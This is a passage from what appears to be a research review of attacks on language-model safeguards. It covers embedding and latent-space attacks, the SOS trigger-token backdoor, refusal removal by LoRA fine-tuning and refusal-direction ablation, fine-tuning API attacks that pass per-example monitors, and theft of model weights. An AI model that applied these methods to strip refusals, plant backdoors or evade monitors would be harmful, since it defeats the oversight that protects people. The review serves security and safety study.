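Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious objection to this kind of test in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They optimised vectors towards the complete answer rather than an opening that agrees to answer, and used questions about writers invented for a benchmark. Llama 2 models that had learned and then unlearned these facts needed between 3.06 and 3.40 added vectors on average to produce the answers. A Llama 2 that had never seen the facts needed 3.07, so the attack worked about as well on a model that had nothing to remember.

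Chen's group then tried to make a model produce strings of random characters. One vector was enough to produce 150 characters, and ten vectors produced more than 400. An attack that can do this is putting the text into the model, so it can't show what information the model already contained.

The objection doesn't apply directly to the Harry Potter test, because Schwinn's group withheld the answers. But it does mean that auditors have to withhold them too, because the success rate of an attack that uses the answers isn't evidence of leftover knowledge. Attackers face the same limit, since someone who needs the answer to compute the vectors learns nothing from the attack. Chen and colleagues suspect that partial knowledge of the answer would often be enough, but they didn't test this.

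### Changing the activations in inner layers

A latent-space attack optimises changes to the activations in the model's inner layers, after the request has entered normally. The loss can be the same as before, with these changes replacing v. Like the embedding attack, it requires control of the software that runs the model.

An inner layer is worth attacking because the model may represent the meaning of a request there, rather than its exact words. Easley and Farquhar work from the loose assumption that earlier layers interpret an instruction and later layers turn that interpretation into a response. If this is roughly right, a change in the middle layers could cause the later layers to process a harmful request as a harmless one, whatever its wording.

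Researchers often limit the size of such changes. Without a limit, an attacker with enough numbers to adjust could probably force almost any output, as Chen's random strings suggest. A limit lets researchers test how small a change is enough, and developers can then train a model to withstand changes of that size.

An attack on a deeper layer isn't necessarily stronger. The developers of circuit breaking tested their models against latent-space attacks and found that few succeeded. Schwinn and colleagues later broke the same models by changing only the input vectors, although they used ten times as many iterations as usual. Success seems to depend at least as much on how hard the researchers search as on which layer they attack.

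### Getting the vectors to the model

The embedding attack doesn't work against a service that accepts only text, because the provider's software looks up the vectors itself. The attacker can't get around this by replacing each optimised vector with the nearest token. Schwinn and colleagues tried that, and the resulting text didn't work. In the attack by Li and colleagues, the vectors stay so close to the originals that converting them back to tokens gives exactly the original request. The group present this as making the attack invisible, but it also means that anyone who typed that text into a chatbot would be sending the request without the attack.

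The vectors don't carry over to other models either. Schwinn and colleagues point out that each model has its own embeddings, so vectors that work on one are meaningless to another. GCG's suffixes, by contrast, are text, which any model can take as input.

Optimised vectors can also help produce text attacks indirectly. Schwinn and colleagues used universal vectors to stop Llama 2 from refusing, then had it write prompts for attacking language models, which it generally declined to do without them. They generated 200 prompts for each request and reported a success rate of 43.6%. The vectors turned Llama 2 into the cooperative assistant that searches such as TAP depend on, but an attacker could get the same help from any capable model that doesn't refuse.

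An attacker can also hide the vectors in a model that other people download. *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models* (Yang, Backes and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that optimises a vector and stores it in the model file as the embedding of one chosen token. Anyone who types that token activates the attack, so it works through an ordinary text box. If a company builds a chatbot on the altered file, an outsider who knows the token can trigger the attack without access to the company's computers.

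The researchers optimised the vector on ten requests and tested it on 100 others. Vicuna-7B answered 96 of them, Mistral answered 82 and Llama 2 answered 60, compared with 51, 30 and 21 under GCG. Using several vectors raised the result for Llama 2 to 88. In other experiments, the hidden token made a model output a chosen false statement or reveal its operator's confidential instructions. The altered models performed exactly as before on a standard language test, because the alteration has no effect until someone uses the token.

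SOS makes a very small direct edit to the model's weights, since the table of embeddings is part of them, though Yang and colleagues describe the weights as unchanged. The attack depends on people downloading models from someone other than the developer, which is common. The official chat version of Llama 2 had about 1.4 million downloads in March 2024, and a compressed copy uploaded by one user had about 250,000. The researchers tried a filter that deletes unlikely words from the input. It removed 99% of the triggers when the trigger was an odd character but as few as 3% when it was an ordinary word. They advise users to check where a model came from.

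Two later papers describe attacks that use program code instead. In *Embedding Poisoning* (2025), the attacker packages a model with code that recognises certain inputs and alters their embeddings as the model runs. *Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation* (2025) describes a similar package, whose code changes the vectors before they reach the first layer. Both assume that the victim will run a stranger's code. An attacker who can get their code run could usually do something worse, such as stealing files, so these attacks add little to an existing security risk. SOS is harder to dismiss because it needs only altered numbers, so a ban on packaged code wouldn't stop it.

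Many models now accept images as well as text. Another part of the model turns the picture into vectors that the language model processes along with the words, so an attacker who adjusts the pixels indirectly adjusts the input vectors. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, each with 256 possible levels, which is close enough to continuous for gradients to work well. Schwinn and colleagues warn that accepting images or audio brings in the weaknesses that researchers have failed to fix in image classifiers. They cite 2023 experiments by Carlini and colleagues, in which image attacks worked on models that accept pictures while the text attacks of the time struggled.

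Optimising an image may be the most practical way to use a continuous attack on someone else's system. If a company's product uses an unchanged public model and lets users upload pictures, an attacker can optimise an image on a downloaded copy of the model and then upload it to the product. The image must still work after any resizing or compression, and the attack is much harder against a closed model.

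A service that accepted vectors directly would be even more exposed. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes how to adjust the input embeddings to make a model's answers safer, while treating the rest of the model as a black box. An attacker could presumably use the same kind of search to make the answers less safe, without seeing the weights. This is a good reason for services to continue accepting only text, images and other ordinary files, as they usually do.

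### What it offers someone who holds the weights

Most people who can run an embedding attack can also change the weights, so they need a reason to choose it over fine-tuning or direct editing. The attack is quick, needs no harmful training data, and leaves the model unchanged. That might make it convenient for someone with a handful of questions. A researcher who wants to check many models for hidden abilities has even more reason to use it.

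Optimising the input vectors directly is awkward for continued misuse, because the attacker has to keep the vectors and supply them with every request, using software that accepts them. A model with altered weights works in any ordinary chat program, and the person who altered it can pass it on to people who know nothing about gradients. SOS removes this disadvantage by storing the vectors in the model file, but doing so changes the weights.

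Embedding attacks also offer only modest savings to anyone who already has the hardware. They have to compute gradients through the whole model, just as LoRA does, so a computer that can run one can often run the other. Fine-tuning may also be more effective. *TamperBench* tested both on 21 open-weight models and found that a form of fine-tuning was typically the most severe attack.

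## Changing the weights by fine-tuning or direct editing

Fine-tuning is ordinary training applied to a finished model. Companies do it for harmless reasons, such as teaching a chatbot the vocabulary of insurance claims. Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals can use the same software with different examples.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Each training example pairs a request, uᵢ, with the answer the model should learn to give, aᵢ. Fine-tuning looks for a change, Δ, to the weights, W, that makes those answers more likely, by reducing the loss

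L(Δ) = −Σ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; W + Δ).

Fine-tuning reduces much the same quantity as GCG and the embedding attack, but it does so by changing the weights W and leaving the request as it is, instead of keeping W fixed and searching for a better input.

Full fine-tuning lets Δ change every weight. This takes far more memory than running the model, because the computer must also store a gradient and some running totals for each weight. Fully fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights requires several data-centre processors.

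LoRA avoids most of the expense. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, LoRA computes Wx + BAx instead and trains only A and B. A is short and wide, and B is tall and narrow, so they contain few numbers. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but an A with ten rows and a B with ten columns have about 82,000 in total. The frozen weights in W can also be stored less precisely. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reports that a 70-billion-parameter model stored at four bits per weight needs at least 35 GB of memory, which a single processor can provide.

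*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) found that LoRA made LLaVA, a family of models that accept images, less safe than full fine-tuning did, even though LoRA trains far fewer numbers. Some harmful examples had got into the training data, and the paper attributes the difference to LoRA learning more efficiently from a small amount of data, including the harmful part. Once the researchers removed the harmful examples, the two methods performed about equally.

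### Ten examples

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how little training it takes to undo refusals. They trained the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 themselves, but could train GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They tested the models on 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the table gives the percentage that got a 5.

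| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama 2, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 |
| 10 examples of an obedient persona | 0 → 87.3 | 0 → 72.1 |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

The starting rates differ because the experiments used different system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. The persona examples contained nothing harmful, but they taught the model a new identity that put obedience first, and it then answered harmful requests addressed to that persona. The figures in that row are the best result for each model.

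Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Training Llama 2 on ten examples took only five updates to its weights. Developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to train the models to refuse, and Qi's group concluded that this refusal training makes only fairly superficial changes to a model.

The underlying reason, according to *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026), is that the model's capabilities remain in its weights. The attacker doesn't have to teach the model chemistry or programming. The model can already produce both a refusal and an answer, and a little training can change which one it produces. This would also explain why the effect extends well beyond the training examples. Lermen and colleagues included no copyright violations in their training data, yet their altered model refused only about a dozen of 103 requests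 to violate copyright.

In jailbreak-tuning, an attacker fine-tunes a model to be especially susceptible to a particular kind of jailbreak prompt, then uses that kind of prompt on it (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025, *Jailbreak-Tuning*).

### Losing safeguards by accident

Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions and answers. People who train on them usually just want a more useful model, but training on either one made both models in the experiment much more likely to give harmful answers. Training on a third collection, of questions about images, raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from zero to 18.8%.

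Qi and colleagues suggest that new training may overwrite what the model learned earlier, or that practice at being helpful may work against refusing. After fine-tuning, models were consistently more likely to comply with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with requests in other categories. Aggressive training settings weakened refusals further, but more passes through the data did not always do so.

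Adding examples of refusals to the training data helps. Mixing 100 of them with the 100 harmful examples reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. With Alpaca, even 1,000 refusals reduced it only from 31.8% to 22.1%. A provider can require such a mixture in its fine-tuning service, but someone training an unrestricted model at home will leave the refusals out.

The accidental damage matters most to businesses that customise an open model and assume its safeguards still work. Qi's group give the example of a tutoring chatbot for high school students that will now discuss things far outside the curriculum. *Snare* reported that suffixes optimised on a base model stopped working on LoRA-adapted versions, but the same customisation may make a plainly worded harmful request more likely to succeed. A business should therefore repeat its safety tests after any fine-tuning, even if the data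 looks harmless.

### What it costs

Qi's group fine-tuned a small version of Llama 2. Lermen and colleagues showed that the 70-billion-parameter version, the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it, was just as easy to change. They used LoRA on one graphics processor and spent less than $200, including the cost of generating the training data.

The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the altered one refused five, a count checked by a person who read its answers. Its general ability didn't suffer. Its scores rose slightly, from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Unaltered Llama 2 models given a simple prompt trick still refused 35% to 55% of the time. But the study mainly counted refusals, so it is weaker evidence of how good the altered model's answers were than of its willingness to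 answer.

The price of removing safeguards has since fallen. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing them from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and from the 8-billion-parameter version for less than $0.50. The paper credits better algorithms, which reduced the processor time from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

The same method works on larger and newer models. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to suppress refusals in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters. They did this only so that they could use the altered model to train another model that searches for prompts. The largest open-weight models need more hardware. At four bits per weight, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 GB, so an attacker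 would have to rent several processors at once. This would still cost a tiny fraction of what it costs to build such a model.

These prices include little human labour, a cost that Apruzzese and colleagues found researchers often leave out. Someone has to find or write the examples, run the training and check that the model still works. Editing the weights directly avoids some of this work.

### Removing the refusal direction

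The activations at any point in a model form a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found a single direction in this space that largely determined whether the model refused.

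To test this, they erased the part of the activations that lay along the direction, and the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added more of it instead, the models refused harmless ones. The second test is important because erasing part of the activations might stop refusals simply by damaging the model. Damage is a much less plausible explanation for why a model would refuse a harmless request.

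The erasing is a projection. If r is a vector of length 1 that points in the refusal direction, and a is an activation vector, the new activation is

a′ = a − (r · a) r.

The number r · a measures how far a points in the refusal direction, and the formula subtracts that much in that direction from a. In two dimensions, if r is (1, 0) and a is (3, 2), the result is (0, 2).

Doing this calculation every time the model runs would be a latent-space attack and would need special software. Arditi's group showed that a one-time edit to the weights has the same effect. It alters the matrices that add to the model's activations so that their outputs have no component along r. The edited model never produces the refusal signal but is otherwise an ordinary model file. According to *Fool's Gold* (2026), the edit takes minutes on consumer hardware and requires no gradient steps or curated training data.

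Without a system prompt, the edited 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 complied with 79.9% of harmful test requests. With Meta's default system prompt, which tells the model to be safe, it complied with only 22.6%, probably because it still followed instructions, including instructions to avoid harmful answers. The system prompt gives little protection, though, because someone who runs their own copy of the model can leave it out. For the Qwen models, the system prompt made little difference.

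Scores on most tests of general ability hardly changed. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 79.9% on MMLU before the edit and 79.8% after it. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The edited models consistently did worse on it. Some of its questions are about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse.

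*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compared fine-tuning with directly editing the weights to remove the refusal direction, using the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Fine-tuning could lower the quality of the answers, while the direct edit did not. The paper also found that the "safety gap", the difference between a model's effective dangerous capabilities with and without its safeguards, widened as models got larger. A small model that stops refusing may have little dangerous knowledge, so the same edit becomes more useful to an attacker as open models improve.

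*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later found separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, rather than a single direction for all of them. These included refusals on safety grounds and refusals because a request was unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Erasing one direction left some refusal components in place, but pushing the activations along any of the directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused.

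*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, reviews two findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. The single direction is therefore an incomplete account of how refusal works, but the results of Arditi's group show that it is enough for someone who only wants to stop the refusals.

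### One edit, many users

Changes to the weights persist, so a user can ask a question in plain language, without special vectors, and doesn't need to know that anyone changed the model.

Changing the weights can remove nearly all refusals at once, often with little effect on general ability, whereas a prompt often works for some requests and fails for others, and may make the answers worse. A prompt that works on a downloaded model will also keep working, since the developer can't update copies that people already have, and prompts are easier to share than model files.

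The change is also easy to pass on, so only one person needs the skill to make it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, points out that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards themselves. That is a fair reason not to treat every download as a threat, but those users can still use what someone else has made. *Badllama 3* describes an adapter (the small matrices that LoRA trains) of less than 100 MB that anyone with Llama 3 can add to their own copy. OpenAI's public study of its own open-weight model also cites "uncensored" models that others have already published.

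Hadley (2026), founder of the online counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, writes in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a closed model can still monitor customers, change the model or shut it off after release. An open-weight model is a file that others can adapt and redistribute, and no one can reliably recall it. Lermen and colleagues therefore urged developers to test what fine-tuning can do before they publish the weights.

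An adapter can be reused only with the model it was made for, so someone has to make a new one for each new release. It also has no effect on a closed service.

### Training a model to be more dangerous

Besides unlocking what a model can already do, fine-tuning can add skills, which neither prompts nor removal of the refusal direction can do. OpenAI tested how much this matters before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, called malicious fine-tuning.

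They imagined an attacker who has technical expertise and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system to simulate that attacker. In one round of training, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to zero and could do so without lowering scores on general benchmarks. In other rounds, they tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology, using specialist data and a web browser, and in hacking, using 264 challenges from security competitions.

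In biology the scores rose substantially. The original model scored zero on written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. The trained version scored above 20%, the researchers' estimate for human experts. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

The researchers compared the trained gpt-oss with a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that didn't refuse. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the trained model scored one point higher on one and lower on the rest. On separate tests run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. The trained model was generally the best of the open-weight models, but often by a small margin. It beat DeepSeek R1 by about three to five points on the SecureBio tests and was level with Kimi K2 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. On most of the biology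 tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the malicious training.

The hacking results were weaker. Training produced a small gain on professional-level challenges, within the margin of error, and o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. In simulated computer networks, no model completed a task without hints. The failures mostly came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands and abandoning promising approaches, which training on hacking challenges didn't fix.

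OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group then concluded that even the maliciously trained model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The study is weaker evidence for added skill than its design might suggest, because Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and letting the model use a browser. These cheaper changes seem to have achieved more than the expensive training. One reason may be that gpt-oss had already had extensive training of the same kind, which left less to gain.

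An attacker may gain more by training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) took open models whose refusals had already been removed and trained them on a leading closed model's answers to harmless scientific questions. The trained models became better at dangerous chemistry tasks. The researchers also trained the open models on their own answers, to check that further training alone didn't explain the improvement. A filter that blocks harmful requests wouldn't stop this method, because the questions sent to the closed model are harmless.

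OpenAI's test may also have underestimated what a determined attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited training data, used simple tools, and didn't try to restore knowledge by further pre-training on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. They also didn't give the other open models the same malicious training, so the comparison understates what those models could do and makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

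METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI hadn't published clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it didn't share them. Outsiders can therefore see how gpt-oss scored against o3 but can't check how close it came to those thresholds.

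Wallace and colleagues point out a further problem with comparing a model to existing open models. If each developer shows that its model is only slightly better than those already available, successive releases could reach a dangerous level without any single one looking like a large step. They therefore recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well.

METR also notes that its review left out actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the weights. Someone else could then cheaply remove any remaining refusals and gain the added skill without doing the retraining.

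## Closed models, fine-tuning services and stolen weights

Prompts found on an open model sometimes work on a closed one, but an outsider can't optimise input vectors for a closed model or edit out its refusal direction, because both need the weights. An outsider may get around this if the provider sells a service that trains a copy of the model on a customer's data, or if someone steals the weights.

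### Training on the provider's computers

A customer of a fine-tuning service uploads example conversations. The provider trains a version of its model to answer as the assistant does in those examples, typically with a method like LoRA. The customer then sends prompts to the tuned version and reads its answers.

A fine-tuning service's customer chooses the training examples and perhaps a few settings. Without white-box access, the customer can't run GCG on the tuned model, change its activations, copy it or pass it on. Fine-tuning attacks can still work: Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples.

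The provider can screen the data before training and filter the requests and answers afterwards. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) describes both kinds of check. OpenAI, for example, rejects a dataset if too many of its examples violate its usage policies. The provider also holds the training data and can keep a record of every request. If it discovers misuse, it can delete the tuned model and close the account.

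### Checking one item at a time

Davies and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that the usual checks have a basic limit. The checks are "pointwise", meaning they judge each training example or answer separately.

Providers allow some requests that contain harmful text, such as a request to translate it, because these have legitimate uses. They also have to allow harmless answers that are typical of the model. Suppose an attacker can build a dataset entirely from such requests and answers, and that together they teach the model to give harmful information in a form only the attacker recognises. A pointwise check, which judges each item separately, can't reject any of them without also rejecting the same item from an honest customer. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help, because no single item breaks the rules.

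Earlier researchers had disguised harmful examples as coded text. Davies and colleagues found that a monitor could often flag such examples, since ordinary customers don't write that way. The new attacks used only material that looked ordinary.

The group tested this on GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using multiple-choice questions about explosives that the model is supposed to refuse. The datasets passed OpenAI's screening, and the tuned models answered 98.4% of 61 new questions correctly. The researchers added two monitors, one for policy violations and one for suspicious exchanges, and counted every blocked answer as a failure. Two versions of the new attack still scored 96.7% and 82.0%, while two older attacks that used coded text scored 34.4% and 16.4%.

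These results are better evidence of a flaw in the checks than of a practical danger. Picking one of four options is much easier than writing usable instructions, and the paper only sketches how an attacker might get longer answers. In the main experiment, the attacker also needed similar questions with known answers to train on. The researchers wrote the answer key using jailbreak prompts on existing closed models, so an easier way to get the same answers already existed. They say they don't consider their attack the most practical one.

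The argument also doesn't apply if a provider looks for patterns across a whole dataset or an account's history. Davies and colleagues expect this to be difficult, because datasets can be very large and an attacker can mix in unrelated material. They also warn of expensive audits and false alarms. But they didn't build such a detector, so how well one would work is still unknown.

### Fewer models to tune

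A provider can also restrict who may use the service, which doesn't require it to recognise bad data. OpenAI is going further and closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages, according to its published schedule. On May 7, 2026 it shut out organisations that had never used the service. On July 2 it shut out those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027 the remaining customers won't be able to start new training.

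Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. For GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" versions of both, that date is January 14, 2027. The schedule gives no reason for the closure, so it isn't evidence that the safety checks failed.

The choice of models was already narrow. In May 2026, a customer complained in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that only versions of GPT-4.1 could be trained on examples, and only o4-mini with reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and OpenAI now recommends a GPT-6 model in its place. So even an attacker who got past every check would get an outdated model.

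Other companies have offered similar services. Davies and colleagues cite 2024 documentation showing that Google offered tuning for its Gemini models and Amazon offered it for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. They also cite Microsoft's documentation on safety evaluations and content filters for tuned OpenAI models. Those offers are two years old and, given OpenAI's withdrawal, may no longer stand. Cloud companies also tune open-weight models for customers, but an attacker has little reason to train one under a company's supervision when they could download it.

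### Who could steal the weights

The research organisation RAND (2024) studied the theft of weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*, using interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere. The report lists 38 methods that could help a thief, including stolen passwords, unknown software flaws, bribery and armed break-ins. RAND found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real targets.

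RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and defines a security level, SL1 to SL5, for each. A system at a given level can probably stop attackers in the corresponding class and those below it, although RAND is less confident about SL5.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary cloud security and multi-factor login |
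| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights stored only on servers, security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes the weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | An isolated network for weights not in production use, eight independent layers |

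The last two rows differ in priority as well as skill. The leading states can run standard operations more than 100 times a year, but they give top priority to only a handful. A laboratory's risk therefore depends partly on how much priority a government gives to stealing its model.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and it still seems not to have been achieved. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the level into detailed requirements for data centres.

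The levels are informed estimates, and the higher ones are the least certain. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. On the higher levels, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The experts agreed that insiders are a major risk.

### What laboratories have disclosed

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone breaking into a leading laboratory and stealing a closed model's weights. RAND counts one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing news reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both companies had already given copies to outsiders, so neither leak required a break-in.

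The lack of confirmed thefts is stronger evidence against theft by criminals than against theft by states. A criminal who stole a famous model would probably try to sell it or demand a ransom, which would likely expose the theft. A state would have good reason to keep it secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the most serious state attacks they knew of had never become public.

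Laboratories have published some information about their defences. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter standard called ASL-3, which it described in *Activating ASL-3 Protections*. The company reported more than 100 security controls, including requiring two people to authorise access to the weights and allowing only approved software on staff computers.

Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This works because the weights of a leading model are very large; RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes. Sending one terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, but about three months at 1 megabit per second. A slow enough connection gives the company time to notice a theft even if the attacker has taken over many of its computers. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and said it hoped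 to make them strict enough that a thief would find it very difficult to finish before being noticed.

ASL-3 is mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, which puts it close to RAND's SL3. It may fall short of SL3 on insiders, because Anthropic listed the more sophisticated ones among the threats it still needed to work on. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic has since committed to keeping at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. This commitment doesn't include a promise to stop state attackers.

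OpenAI has published less detail about protecting weights. In September 2026 it announced that its model Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, during which the company isolated its training systems more strictly and expanded monitoring. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the new requirements also included stronger protection of the weights, but neither account explains what that involves. Outsiders therefore can't place OpenAI on RAND's scale.

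An attacker can also get around a closed model's filters without stealing anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes two failures Anthropic disclosed that August. In one, a setting meant for internal use had switched off the biological weapons filters and the logging of flagged messages on the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. About 50,000 people had access over 11 months. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse.

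In the other failure, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to models they weren't supposed to use. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which was exposed without its biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic couldn't have ended their access.

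### What disappears with the weights

Many of a closed model's protections are separate programs or company procedures that a thief doesn't need to copy. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, have identical weights, according to a review on ai.rud.is (2026) of the company's risk report, but Fable 5 has classifiers that block more requests, and Mythos 5 is available only by invitation. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5.

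OpenAI describes four layers of protection against people who want to use Astra for hacking. The model is trained to refuse harmful requests, classifiers check for abuse as it runs, further detection takes place afterwards, and the model behaves more cautiously for accounts that look risky. Some of the classifiers read the model's internal activations, but they are separate from the model, so whoever runs a stolen copy can leave them out. A stolen copy is also free of account bans and request limits, and the developer can't correct weaknesses in it that are discovered later.

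Refusal training would survive a theft because it is in the weights. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreak prompts about hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But evidence from open-weight models suggests that a thief could remove most of those refusals with a little fine-tuning or a direct edit to the weights, and nobody would be screening the training data.

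A stolen model also lacks knowledge of any material the developer kept out of the training data, so the thief has to find that material and teach it to the model.

The thief also needs suitable computers and a description of the model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers. RAND considers these the only two requirements for misusing stolen weights and thinks neither is much of an obstacle. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and an attacker might be able to work it out from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, but that assumes access to the right processors, and a model that takes up terabytes won't fit on a home computer.

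A model fine-tuned through a provider's service still has nearly all the protections that someone who steals the weights avoids. Fine-tuning may weaken the model's refusals, but the provider can still filter its answers, monitor the account and shut the model off. The attack by Davies and colleagues gets past some of the filters but leaves them all in place.

### Criminals and states

An ordinary criminal can get access to a fine-tuning service much more easily than to a laboratory's weights, because it takes only an account and very little money. But the provider's filters and the age of the models on offer limit the effect, and the customer leaves evidence with a company that may report them. The attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were researchers' experiments, so they don't show that criminals use this method. OpenAI's closure of its fine-tuning service also removes one of the best-known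 options.

Stealing weights would give a criminal a far better model but take far more effort and money. RAND puts the best criminal groups among the attackers that SL3 security should stop, so they might succeed against a laboratory with weaker security. They would then need expensive hardware to run the model. Extortion may be a more realistic motive than using the model, since a company might pay a great deal to keep its weights private. A criminal who only wants a model that doesn't refuse can download an open-weight one and modify it.

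For a state, a fine-tuning service offers little, because the provider, often a foreign company, would have a record of everything the state asked. Stolen weights would let the state use a leading model in private and could also save it money. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and these figures exclude the years of research behind the models. A state that already employs hackers can attack one more company for much less than it spent building that ability. RAND's report includes an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations.

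A state or a rival company may also get much of what it wants without the weights, through distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies said that six AI firms based in China had done this on a large scale to copy abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation needs only text access, and the copier decides whether the new model refuses anything. However, the new model is only an imitation, and the provider may notice the large number of requests and block them.

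Research secrets are another target. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a thief can learn some of them from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A limit on outgoing data works well against the theft of terabytes of weights, but it is useless against this kind of theft. The thief would still have to train a model to use the secrets, so they are worth most to states and companies with large computing budgets.

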